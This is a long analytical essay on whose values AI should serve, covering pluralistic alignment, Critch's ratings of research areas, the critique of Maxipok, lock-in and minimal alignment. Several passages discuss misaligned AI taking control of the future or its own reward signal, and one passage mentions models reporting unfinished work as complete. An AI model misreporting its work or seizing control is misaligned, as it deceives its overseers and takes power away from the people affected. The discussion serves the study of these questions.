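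Developers might still choose AI's values even if researchers moved from extinction to pluralism. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of choices. First-order choices are about which values to use and how to measure them, while second-order choices are about who has legitimate authority to make the first-order ones and by what process. A company could survey people in fifty countries and still decide alone whom to ask, how to combine the answers and whether to act on them. Kasirzadeh calls superficial pluralism of this kind "pluralistic value-washing".

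In the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, Kasirzadeh (2024) said that researchers writing about pluralistic alignment choose among methods without much justification, so their assumptions about legitimacy stay implicit. She also noted that they show little concern with safety questions. Developers' authority therefore goes unexamined even in work that is not about extinction, which suggests that the focus on extinction is at most one of the causes.

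The most direct reply to this criticism is that a system no one can direct serves no group's values. LaCroix writes that an AI has no inherent values, only objectives that people program into it. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the AI trained to paint a barn challenges that assumption, since training might leave a system pursuing something nobody chose. In that case shareholders and stakeholders would both lose, and choosing a fairer target would help neither. Two of LaCroix's three axes, bad proxies and poor oversight, are also subjects of technical alignment research.

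The reply holds for a superintelligence that no one can control, but not for today's chatbots, whose answers developers already influence. A forum post, *Who is AGI for and who benefits from AGI*, proposes working on control and legitimacy at the same time, because AI development will continue whether or not philosophers agree about values.

### Developers as guardians

O'Sullivan's main charge is that the people building AI have claimed authority by putting a hypothetical catastrophe at the centre of debate and casting themselves as "humanity's reluctant guardians", a role that calls for huge investment and little regulation. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that stories of existential risk help justify leaving control of advanced AI to a few.

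The warning that this technology could kill everyone does not by itself justify a company building it. The company also has to claim that somebody will build it anyway and that its rivals would be less careful. MIRI accepts the warning but wants governments to stop everyone, including the companies that present themselves as careful. O'Sullivan's remedies include making developers demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Many people who fear extinction would support both.

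His complaint is therefore strongest against executives who warn about AI while building it, though even their authority may not come from the warnings. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the other by Anthropic's, Dario Amodei. Both essays present advanced AI as the next step in human progress and imply that firms like OpenAI and Anthropic are indispensable to making it go well. Both promise benefits, such as shared prosperity or the defeat of most diseases, and mention risks as qualifications. If such promises can support a firm's claim to be a steward of AI, the firm could still make that claim without talking about extinction. The paper is a close reading of two texts, so it cannot show whether readers were persuaded.

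AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes the compatible point that enthusiasts and people warning of extinction both prop up an image of AI as supremely capable. Swoboda and colleagues think technology executives are prominent in policy debates mainly because they already had power and resources. O'Sullivan's account of OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 fits that explanation better than his own. When the board tried to dismiss Altman over concerns about his candour, employees threatened to leave and Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire them. Altman returned and board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that talk of superintelligence gives way to capital when the two conflict. Such talk is therefore unlikely to be the main source of the company's power, though it may help make that power look respectable.

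Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, raised a less dramatic version of the worry, warning that once every problem becomes a safety problem, the available solutions shrink to audits, evaluations and reporting rules. Citing the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he compared this to the Truman administration's "right to safety". The administration meant to protect Black Americans from mob violence, but by defining the problem as lawless violence, it turned reform toward modernising the police and made violence by the state harder to challenge. Chen advised people concerned with AI's present harms to resist the broad "safety" label. He agreed with Yudkowsky about separate names, though for nearly opposite reasons, and disagreed with Nelson.

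### Concentrated power as a catastrophic risk

Many people who work on existential risk would answer that they already study who controls AI. Loi and colleagues acknowledge in a note that the longtermists Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among their "grand challenges". Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known computer scientists to warn of catastrophe, has published on how several countries could jointly govern the laboratories building advanced AI. His *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* counts political power great enough to disrupt the world order among the stakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of risks up to and including existential threats, warns that five companies control the main models and that such concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse.

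Experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated 24 risks and thought five of them, including power centralisation, were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations. They considered developers and governing bodies most responsible for AI's risks, and judged users and the public most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes this mismatch as a source of misaligned incentives, which is close to LaCroix's distinction between shareholders and stakeholders.

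These examples show that some people worried about catastrophe do consider power, but they don't fully answer the critics. Naming a risk in a survey takes much less effort than working on it. A researcher can also work hard on preventing an AI-enabled dictatorship without addressing who should choose the values of an ordinary chatbot, and a company that would never attempt a coup still settles thousands of moral questions for its users.

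### What the critics would stop

Critics who ask for broader participation rarely say which research should end to make room for it. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes the 2023 article as a call for more sociotechnical work. After a workshop at Stanford that year, he said the best hope was to combine deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* proposes topics that would "extend" existing safety research, and LaCroix says his framework complements technical work rather than replacing it.

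Loi and colleagues go further and want longtermists to give up the method that assigns overwhelming value to preventing unlikely extinctions. But they don't name any project that should close, and they approve of the companies' tests for whether models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

A critic who only asks for more research on who controls AI's values has not shown that extinction research does any harm. If funding is fixed, the critic needs to explain which project should lose money and why the loss would be worth it. Yudkowsky's side needs to explain the same thing when it calls work on values a distraction.

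Much of what the critics want is institutional change rather than research. O'Sullivan proposes that citizens' assemblies get real authority over contentious uses of AI such as facial recognition, that workers share in decisions about the software that manages them, and that the public or cooperatives own key computing resources. A city could set up such an assembly without taking any researchers away from work on extinction. Public ownership of computing resources could affect that work, however, because safety researchers need computing power and the new owners would decide how much they got.

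## The case from within existential-risk research for working on whose values AI serves

Some people who accept that AI could cause human extinction also want more work on whose values it serves. Andrew Critch, who defined existential safety in 2020, argued that research on how groups make decisions would itself make extinction less likely. In January 2026 Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, published a paper arguing that the values guiding the future may matter as much as whether humanity survives. The two arguments are independent, and if either is right, someone who cares above all about the long-term future might welcome a researcher's move from technical alignment to work on values.

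### Critch's ratings

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten areas of AI research to help people who wanted to reduce extinction risk decide what to study. He rated each area out of ten on how much new contributions would help existential safety. He also rated how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030.

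Five of the areas bear on whose values AI serves. Preference learning, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, studies how to infer what people want in a form that can guide an AI system. Fairness research tries to make learning systems' decisions fair under a stated definition. Computational social choice uses algorithms to model and carry out group decisions, such as electing a candidate or dividing a public budget. Interpretability research makes a system's reasoning easier to understand. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people and institutions responsible for what their systems do.

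| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 7/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
| Computational social choice | 7/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 | 4/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 6/10 | 2/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 | 5/10 |

Critch rated an area's neglect by how far its technical progress fell short of what he thought the world needed, so a popular area could still score high on neglect. He called the scores "entirely subjective" and said he had formed them with almost no deference to other researchers. His reasoning therefore deserves more attention than the numbers.

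The low mark for preference learning is surprising, since he agreed that it helps with technical alignment. But in marking helpfulness, he considered everyone who might use a result, including people with no interest in safety. He expected companies to use preference learning mostly to model consumers well enough to sell products and advertisements. He had a similar complaint about alignment research in general, which he thought would make powerful systems usable sooner and leave governments less time to negotiate treaties about them.

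He also expected preference learning to boom without help from anyone worried about extinction. In 2011, a talk by the computer scientist Andrew Ng convinced him that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment research. In 2020, he had the same feeling that alignment would take off and create a need for work on what he called "AI civility". His prediction that alignment would take off has held up well, as training on human ratings is now a standard step in making a chatbot.

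Multiplying Critch's ratings for helpfulness and neglect, which he did not do himself, gives a rough idea of how his priorities would change between 2020 and 2030. Interpretability falls from 48 to 16, because he expected companies to fund it to speed up their own product development, while computational social choice falls only from 35 to 28. Accountability ranks first in both years. The ratings are one person's impressions rather than measurements, so small differences between the products are not meaningful.

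### Why group decisions might bear on extinction

Critch begins his argument for social choice with the pressure companies will face to sell powerful AI once they can make it reliably do what its user wants. Sales bring in money and information, and the public and political leaders would resent a company that kept such a tool to itself. He therefore expected many people and organisations to have their own aligned AI systems.

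A world full of such systems would change quickly and be hard to understand. People would struggle to follow important developments, let alone hold the economy accountable for keeping humans alive. Elsewhere in the post, Critch calculates how safe each decision to hand some control to an AI system would need to be. If people make a million such decisions, each must be about 99.99994% safe for even a 55% chance that none ends in disaster, since 0.9999994 raised to the millionth power is about 0.55.

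He thought algorithms would have to do part of the governing, because humans could not monitor events at that speed. Somebody would first have to work out how these algorithms should weigh the interests of everyone affected. He considered computational social choice the most mature part of computer science for this, though still far from ready. He did not want to leave the problem to future AI systems, because people who had never studied it would not be able to tell whether the answers were reasonable.

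Critch used "governance demands" for social and political pressure on developers, such as the demand that AI be fair or that it not lead to extinction. He thought legislators rarely impose a standard that looks technically impossible. If a method for meeting the standard is ten years away, companies can say that nobody could comply, but that excuse is much weaker if the method is one year away or already published. Researchers can therefore make a future law possible by working on the technical problem before anyone proposes it. He considered this the most important thing a computer scientist could do for existential safety, and he warned against exaggerating how complete the solutions were.

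His reasons for valuing fairness and accountability also concern power. He wrote that it is unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say. He hoped that researchers who took fairness seriously would resist releasing systems that put the world under one group's control. To argue for accountability, he compared AI companies with drug companies, which need authorisation to create synthetic viruses, must follow set safety procedures and undergo outside audits. In 2020, no comparable rules applied to a technology company trying to build a superintelligence in a private laboratory.

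The argument is weak where it claims that research makes laws possible. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a company that made medical equipment, pointed out in the comments that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development and testing, and can keep a product off the market if the records are not good enough. Governments could impose the same rules on companies building powerful AI without any new computer science. He concluded that fairness, interpretability and accountability research deserved lower marks because tractable alternatives existed.

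His example shows that some demands can be made before the research is done, but others probably can't. An inspector can check a company's records with today's methods. But a law requiring an AI system to give everyone's interests fair weight would need a definition of fair weight and a test for it, and both are research problems.

### The objections to a low mark for alignment

Critch's post listed a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, led by Paul Christiano, as worth studying. Christiano thought the post had left out the standard case for alignment research. In that argument, AI systems may end up competently pursuing things nobody wants, and this becomes less likely if developers gain better control over what their systems try to do.

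Critch mentioned only two ways alignment might help. It could serve as a metaphor for aligning technology with society, or it could help someone build an AI powerful enough to police all the others, which he compared to taking over the world. Christiano also opposed taking over the world, but noted that aligned AI might simply help people negotiate and draft agreements.

They also disagreed about what happens when research makes AI more reliable. Critch assumed that companies release a system once it reaches some fixed level of reliability. Better research then brings the release forward and leaves the released system no more reliable than it would have been. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company releases a system when its marks for reliability and speed add up to 10. It would have released one with 5 for each, but new research raises reliability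 to 7, so it can release a slower system with a speed of 3. The public gets a more reliable product. (These numbers are invented.)

Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that treating it as the only factor seemed roughly correct. Neither man offered data. The failures Ryan Greenblatt described in 2026, such as models reporting unfinished work as complete, suggest that companies will release a system with known faults if it is useful enough in other ways. That fits Christiano's view somewhat better.

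Christiano also doubted that aligned AI would need new methods of collective choice. Firms and governments could use aligned AI as they use other tools, and AI systems representing individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He cared a great deal about improving institutions, but thought most of this work would not look like AI research and that computer scientists might not be the best people to do it.

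Critch argued that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power does not automatically make a society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems to fit into society and not only serve their users, so that outsiders could see what a system was doing and that it was fair. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over the system. He had come to think that problems of this kind were a more likely cause of existential failure than individual systems working against their own users or makers.

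Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, was much more optimistic than Critch that governance would cope with AI by default. But he argued that even if Critch was right about the risks, something very close to preference learning would help existential safety. Governments will usually state their demands in ordinary language, such as a requirement that a chatbot almost never deceive people into thinking it is human. An engineer then has to turn a vague phrase into a training signal, which is what much preference learning is for, and check that the system still behaves as intended in new situations. By this reasoning, preference learning is one of the main tools for meeting the demands Critch cared about. Another commenter added that work on fairness and social choice would itself need preference learning, because people's ideas of fairness probably don't reduce to a simple formula.

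Shah's objection weakens the ratings more than Christiano's does. The argument that companies will pay for preference learning anyway, so one more researcher adds little, is about neglect, which Critch rated separately, and is no reason to call the work unhelpful. His low helpfulness rating therefore has to depend on the claim that faster progress brings dangerous systems into use too soon.

The commenter Nisan questioned whether companies would pay for enough alignment. A product can pass internal review and provoke no lawsuits while still being too poorly aligned to trust with the world's survival. Nisan concluded that aligning AI with single users and aligning it with groups would both need special effort, because the market might supply neither. Experience since 2020 fits that view, as companies have spent heavily on making chatbots follow instructions, and the chatbots still fail to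 do so in ways their makers did not intend.

### Who would use the methods

Vanessa Kosoy, who also works on alignment, summarised the choice by describing three outcomes. In the worst, nobody can align powerful AI with anyone, and the future contains almost nothing of value to people. In the middle outcome, developers can align an AI system with its user but society cannot align AI systems as a whole, so a small minority gains absolute power or rival factions go to war. In the best, both kinds of alignment keep pace with AI's abilities and everyone benefits.

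Kosoy thought the choice between prioritizing single-user and group alignment depended on how quickly each would progress by default, how hard each was, whether one had to come first, and how bad minority rule would be for everyone else. Kosoy was not convinced that Critch had shown group alignment should be the main focus. By these criteria, someone who expects single-user alignment to be very hard, as Yudkowsky does, has good reason to put it first, while someone who expects companies to solve it anyway should work on group alignment.

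Christiano then asked why a group that had already gained great power would use technical methods for sharing it. The same problem applies to pluralistic alignment and social choice, because a company can ignore any method that researchers invent. Kosoy's answer was regulation. States claim a monopoly on violence because they could not uphold the law without one, and Kosoy thought they might have to enforce broad access to advanced AI for a similar reason. The research is then useful only if politicians act on it, which returns the argument to Critch's hope that published solutions make laws easier to pass.

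Daniel Filan worried that Critch was too friendly to governance demands in general. Regulators sometimes write rules that protect established companies from new competitors or restrict legitimate activities they don't understand. More people having a say doesn't guarantee a better decision. Critch defended the European Union's data protection law because it set the precedent that governments could tell technology companies what to do with data at all, leaving the details open to improvement. He valued fairness research for a similar reason, adding that people fight less when things are fairer. But he agreed with Filan that safety researchers should support only demands that are in fact legitimate.

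### Where pluralistic alignment would fall on the scale

Critch did not rate pluralistic alignment, which Sorensen and colleagues described four years later, so this argument is an inference from his reasons. Steerable pluralism resembles preference learning, the area he rated joint lowest, because it makes a product more attractive to customers with different outlooks. By his reasoning, companies would develop it anyway, and more research would mainly help them sell products sooner.

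Methods for deciding together what an AI system should do resemble computational social choice, which he rated 7. Distributional pluralism may or may not help with such decisions. A company might use a model of a population's opinions for market research, while a public body might use it to inform a vote on what an AI system may do.

The inference about steerable pluralism is weakest for people whom companies have little reason to serve. Companies may never find it worth the cost to build a model that faithfully represents the outlook of people who speak a small language in a poor country. Research on steering models toward that outlook could therefore remain neglected for decades, though it might still do little to prevent extinction.

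The high mark for collective choice also needs qualifying, because social choice theory deals mainly with how to combine people's preferences once somebody has decided whom to ask and which method to use. Kasirzadeh's question about who has legitimate authority to make those decisions remains open. Critch himself pointed readers to a paper in which Seth Baum argues against treating social choice as a complete answer to the ethics of AI.

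A funder who followed Critch would therefore support some projects on pluralism and ignore others. They would not accept the usual complaint that such projects distract from preventing extinction, even if a project on collective choice took staff from a team working on single-user alignment.

### Maxipok

Critch defended work on collective values as a means of survival. The Forethought paper considers values that make the future better or worse without affecting whether humanity survives. It criticises Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids an existential catastrophe. On a strict reading, the rule makes reducing existential risk the sole priority for anyone who gives future people the same weight as present ones.

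*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) accepts that the long-run effects of present decisions matter most, so it does not repeat Loi and colleagues' objections to longtermism. It also uses Bostrom's broad definition of existential catastrophe, which includes the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Under this definition, it would be an existential catastrophe if a misaligned AI took control and made the future worthless, even if it kept a few humans alive. Preventing that is already a priority under Maxipok. The dispute is about futures that are much worse than they could have been but still worth having.

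The paper describes a case in which following Maxipok leads to the worse choice. Terrorists have gained access to weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that risk to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make society permanently more authoritarian, lowering the value of civilisation at all future times by 5%. If survival without the government is worth 1, refusing to form it has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, while forming it has an expected value of 1 × 0.95 = 0.95. Following Maxipok would still mean forming the government, because a 5% loss is not drastic enough to count as a catastrophe.

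### Survival and value

Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The expected value of the future is then P × K, counting a catastrophe as zero. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares an action x with a baseline b, in which someone simply wastes the same time or money:

Gain = (P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

An action can be valuable because it makes catastrophe less likely or because it makes a surviving future better. Maxipok is a safe guide if the gain from making a surviving future better is always tiny.

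That would be true if almost every possible future were either very good or nearly worthless, a condition the paper calls Dichotomy. All the surviving futures would then have about the same value, so nobody could do much to raise K, and the only useful thing to do would be to raise P. But if surviving futures can have any value between the extremes, an action may do a lot of good without changing P.

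Suppose that the probability of avoiding catastrophe (P) is 0.8 and the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it (K) is 0.2, on a scale from 0 for catastrophe to 1 for the best future humanity could achieve. With these hypothetical figures, the overall expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Raising P by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, while raising K by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, four times as much. There is also more to gain from improving K, because removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.04, while making every surviving future ideal would add 0.64.

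The comparison so far assumes that raising K by a point costs the same as raising P by a point, which nobody has shown. In the next table, a fixed budget spent on survival raises P by 0.01, for a gain of 0.002. The rows show what the same budget might gain if spent on values.

| Assumption about the work on values | Expected rise in K | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| As effective per point as work on survival | 0.01 | 0.008 |
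| Costs four times as much per point | 0.0025 | 0.002 |
| Has a one-in-ten chance of working | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| Costs twice as much, with a half chance of working and a half chance of lasting | 0.00125 | 0.001 |

The fourfold advantage disappears easily. In the last row, three fairly modest handicaps are enough to make survival the better investment. A more pessimistic estimate of survival does the same. If P is 0.1, which is above MIRI's estimate, and K stays at 0.2, a point of P is worth twice as much as a point of K, before considering costs.

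Neglect may be a reason to work on whose values AI serves. Will MacAskill guessed in 2026 that effective altruists and AI safety researchers devote between ten and a hundred times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety as to preventing a small group of people from using AI to gain extreme power. The cheapest and most promising projects on concentrated power may therefore not have been done yet. However, his guess covers only concentrated power, which is one part of the question of whose values AI serves.

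### Whether futures are so sharply divided

Bostrom expected surviving futures to be similar because he thought many reasonably good civilisations would approach the best possible course over time, much as a planet's gravity draws in any object that comes close enough. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded by them.

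A more economic version of the idea is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on doing good. The paper argues that they might instead spend that money on endless temples to a favoured god, or on trying to be richer than one another.

One could also defend Dichotomy by arguing that goodness has a ceiling. If a hundred billion happy and free people living in peace on a restored Earth is already close to the best possible future, most futures without a catastrophe might come close to it too. But a ceiling on goodness doesn't imply a limit on badness. A future with ten times as much torment seems about ten times as bad, so futures in which humanity survives could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

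Another defence takes the opposite view, that the best uses of resources are perhaps a thousand times better than ordinary ones, so any civilisation that missed them would be close to worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin. In one survey, over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus. The paper remains agnostic, which seems right because no one has had the experiences in question.

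Its best reply works even if the best uses of resources are that much better. Different groups may control different parts of space and use them for different ends. If groups with excellent values control 30% of the resources and everyone else produces little of value, the future has about 30% of the value it could have had. Raising their share to 31% would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

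This reply assumes that no single power gains control of the world. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to do so, as Yudkowsky does, has more reason to focus on whether that one system is safe. Even then, if the superintelligence obeyed a person, the value of the future could vary greatly depending on who that person was.

### Whether better values would last

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, also questions how long the benefits of work on AI values would last. She had noticed that longtermists now worry much more about extreme concentrations of power, but found little written explanation of why. Most attempts to change the distant future fade within years or centuries. Later generations can replace a bad constitution or reject their grandparents' values, but they can't undo extinction. A project that prevents extinction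 might therefore matter for trillions of years, while one that improves an AI system's values might matter for twenty years.

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that advanced AI could make some decisions permanent, which it calls lock-in. A government might give AI systems the job of enforcing its constitution. Unlike human officials, these systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and compare themselves with the originals to check that their goals had not changed. Settling space might have a similar effect. If distance makes a star system much easier to defend than to attack, the groups that first divide up space could keep their shares indefinitely.

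An arrangement can start out temporary and become permanent later. A dictator might hold power for ten years, use that time to find a way to hold it for twenty more, and have advanced AI before those twenty years are over. The paper rates some kind of lock-in this century as at least as likely as extinction, but gives no calculation.

Hutchinson takes the reply seriously but is not fully persuaded. She grants that natural death has ended many dictatorships and that AI might remove that limit by making rulers immortal. But she also notes that new technology has often upset the balance of power, and that advanced AI would bring much new technology very quickly. When a commenter suggested that the first missions to other galaxies would lock in their senders' values, she wondered whether faster probes might later overtake them.

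Preventing extinction isn't permanent either. Ben Millwood pointed out in the comments that saving humanity this century has an enormous effect only if the risk later becomes very low and stays there. If the risk were always 10% per century, making this century perfectly safe would lengthen humanity's expected future by only one century. People who expect the risk to fall usually argue that once humanity settles space, no single disaster could reach everyone. Millwood noted that the distances between settlements might protect ideas and social structures as well as lives.

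If the fading objection is right and only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, the sensible aim is to keep some civilisation of human origin going. An AI that killed everyone and spread through space would satisfy that aim, so alignment would no longer be a priority, as *Beyond Existential Risk* observes. Anyone who replies that a civilisation run by such an AI could be worthless is assuming that the AI's values would last, and so accepts at least one kind of lock-in.

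MacAskill made a related point in reply to Hutchinson. He gave a less than 1% chance to an event before 2100 that would stop life from Earth ever spreading to the stars, reasoning that an AI that defeated humanity would spread in its place. He gave a more than 50% chance to an event that would meaningfully change the long-term value of civilisation. He described AI safety as a question of "who we want to guide the future". On that description, making an AI controllable and choosing whom it should serve are parts of the same problem.

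His figures depend on treating an AI civilisation as a continuation of ours, and they don't measure how easily anyone could improve the outcome. He conceded that uncertainty about the effects of our actions lowers the second figure, but not enough to change his view.

### What kind of work on values the argument supports

*Beyond Existential Risk* recommends international agreements to slow the development of advanced AI, clauses that force governments to renew major treaties or let them lapse, and a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. It also recommends keeping any one company or country from dominating the institutions that govern advanced AI, and encouraging wide moral debate before anything becomes permanent. These projects have little to do with how a chatbot answers political questions, but pluralistic alignment could contribute to the moral debate, for instance if Overton-pluralistic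 models showed people good arguments for views they had never considered.

The paper lists the goals of the first AI systems with human-level abilities among the things that could shape the future indefinitely. A chatbot's present values would matter in this way only if they influenced those later systems. Today's training methods and company rules might carry over, or developers might discard them within a few years.

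Caring about which values guide the future is also different from wanting every group's values represented. The paper suggests that giving "better moral worldviews" a slightly larger share of space could improve the very long run. Someone who was sure their own values were best could use the same reasoning to justify excluding everyone else. The paper's emphasis on moral uncertainty, shared power and open reflection counts against that, and a pluralist could fairly argue that people are more likely to notice their mistakes in a world that keeps many views alive. But this argument supports pluralism as protection against error, and it would weaken if people ever became confident that they had found the right answer.

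Hutchinson thought some of the recent shift toward these problems was justified. Alignment has looked more promising than many people expected, AI has progressed too fast for governments to keep up but slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, and American institutions seem weaker than she would have hoped. She also listed causes of the shift that she did not consider good reasons for it. The crisis on OpenAI's board made the pursuit of power more vivid, American politics became more divided, and concern about concentrated power is easier to share with allies who find extinction far-fetched. She gave risks other than extinction somewhat more priority than before, but suspected that she was partly following the crowd.

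At a meeting on existential security in February 2026, MacAskill asked participants where they would assign a very capable person who could work on anything. Sixteen people answered, and he warned that they might not represent the rest. Together they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first and misaligned, power-seeking AI second. The character of AI systems, the option closest to pluralistic alignment, came sixth out of nine.

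## Whether how to align AI can be studied apart from whose values it follows

Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that technical work should come first. This argument assumes that developers can solve the technical problem without settling whose values an AI will follow. If so, researchers lose little by leaving questions about values until later. Otherwise, developers who postpone those questions still answer them by default, through whatever data, rules and tests they use.

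Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, described the usual division between technical alignment and the normative problem of what values AI systems should follow. They thought the normative problem had received relatively little attention. A review of the field, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), likewise found that research centred on the technical side.

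In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gave the name "simple thesis" to the idea that researchers can solve the technical problem first and add any values they like afterwards. He doubted it because the methods may favour some values over others. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, which resembles utilitarianism, the theory that the right act produces the most happiness overall. A system trained this way may treat violating someone's rights as acceptable if doing so increases its total reward.

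One of Gabriel's examples was that few systems in 2020 could grasp what a "reason" is, as Kantian ethics would require. Today's chatbots discuss reasons and rights fluently, but this does not show that they would respect a right when violating it earned more reward.

Researchers who choose an alignment target because it is the easiest to measure are also making a choice about values. Dale and Saad point out that social scientists know how to measure human preferences, while ideas such as compassion are hard to measure. Technical proposals often assume that AI should follow human preferences, although some people are sadists and humanity's moral record is poor.

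### The "central dogma"

In a thread for beginners' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller asked why alignment researchers considered human values but not those of animals. One participant answered that the hard part is getting an AI to follow any particular values, and that choosing whose values it follows is a much smaller part of the difficulty. Another compared this belief to the premise in molecular biology that DNA makes RNA and RNA makes protein. Miller called it the "central dogma" of AI safety and worried that researchers who relied on it might be badly underestimating the problem.

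Defenders of studying the two questions separately pointed to problems that arise whichever person the AI serves. They said that human values are complex, that an AI might take control of its own reward signal, and that it is hard to specify how its values should change over time. They also cited inner alignment, which is a problem even for a goal as simple as making as much diamond as possible. One participant added that a single person already has many conflicting wants, so an AI that could resolve them well would have solved much of the problem of serving several people.

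Researchers also had a practical reason to believe that how to align AI can be studied apart from whose values it follows. The belief keeps them from fighting over politics and whose values should win. One defender acknowledged that this is a reason to promote the belief whether or not it is true, though he also thought it was true. Because researchers benefit from agreeing, their wide agreement is weaker evidence for the belief than it would otherwise be.

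Miller replied that aligning AI with one person might not help resolve conflicts between people's interests. In another discussion, a commenter thought that aligning an AI with one person was much harder than extending that success to a group. Miller suspected that the extension was harder, and bet that aligning AI with one human would solve less than 20% of the problem of aligning it with all humans. Neither had measurements, but Miller had good reason for concern, because many people would happily use an obedient AI to hurt others, so success with one user can increase the danger to everyone else.

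A participant suggested that mathematics had already solved the problem of combining preferences. Under a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if individuals and the group all meet certain standards of rationality, and the group respects unanimous preferences, the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Here each U measures how much one person values an outcome, and each w is the weight given to that person. Miller objected that people are not rational in this sense and that groups would never agree to hand over their decisions to such a formula. The theorem also does not specify the weights, so somebody still has to decide how much each person counts. Suppose Ann values plan X at 10 and plan Y at 0, while Ben values X at 0 and Y at 6. With equal weights, X wins by 10 to 6. Doubling Ben's weight makes Y win by 12 to 10.

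Combining people's preferences can create a danger that doesn't arise with only one person. A forum analysis examined a version of Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition in which simulated delegates, one for each person, negotiate in a parliament. The rules gave an advantage to people who wanted to hurt others, and the advantage grew with the harm they wanted to inflict. An AI that carried out this procedure perfectly might produce a terrible outcome, so studying the procedure is work on preventing catastrophe.

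### What nearly everyone wants to avoid

Miller had made his argument at greater length in *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022). He imagined a household robot serving two parents, a teenager, a toddler and a grandparent with Alzheimer's disease, whose wishes often conflict. He also imagined an AI advising a platoon of soldiers, whose officers, enemies and civilian neighbours all have a stake in what the AI does. He asked whether "aligned" meant aligned with the buyer, the most frequent user, the people most affected, or whoever was most likely to sue.

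The best answer he received was to ask less of alignment. One commenter wrote that it need only rule out "a range of horrible results", above all human extinction. The commenter could live under a government with different values, but not under one that might rationally decide to kill him. Another thought AI could improve the world in ways almost everyone would like, such as by curing people who are dying of cancer.

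Gabriel calls this a minimalist conception of alignment, in contrast to the maximalist aim of finding the best values for a whole society or the world. Yudkowsky once set an even lower standard, writing that he would accept a powerful AI that did one decisive piece of engineering if the chance of it killing more than a billion people was less than 50%. Most disputes about values don't affect whether an AI meets that standard.

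Miller replied that people disagree even about curing ageing and that some groups want humanity to go extinct. The existence of such groups is a weak objection, because a target can lack unanimous support and still be much easier to agree on than a position on abortion. He argued more persuasively that an AI could meet the minimal target of sparing humanity as a whole and still make conflicts between nations, religions and companies far more dangerous.

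A commenter on Miller's post compared the debate to arguing over a rocket's destination before anyone knows whether it will explode on the launch pad. Miller answered that the destination matters a lot if most people would enjoy seeing rockets rain fire on their enemies. The analogy supports working on the engine, but it also implies that the destination must be settled by the time the rocket can fly. If engineers need five years to make it fly and governments need ten to agree on where it may go, governments can't wait for the engineers to finish.

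### Whether safety itself depends on values

The minimal answer works only if developers can define "horrible results" without first solving the problem of human values. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong doubted they could. He considered Yudkowsky's test, in which an AI must put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells on a plate, without killing everyone as a side effect. Many researchers would consider an AI safe if it passed, and would expect to add human values later.

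Armstrong argued that such a powerful AI would affect the world whatever it did, so it would have to judge which effects mattered. Suppose making the strawberries unbalanced the Earth slightly, and this would noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. This effect would be far larger than killing every human if measured by the mass displaced. But people would barely care about the orbits, and they would not want the AI to kill them to correct the imbalance. Which effects count as large or dangerous therefore depends on what people value. The AI would also have to decide who could use any powerful machines it had built for the task.

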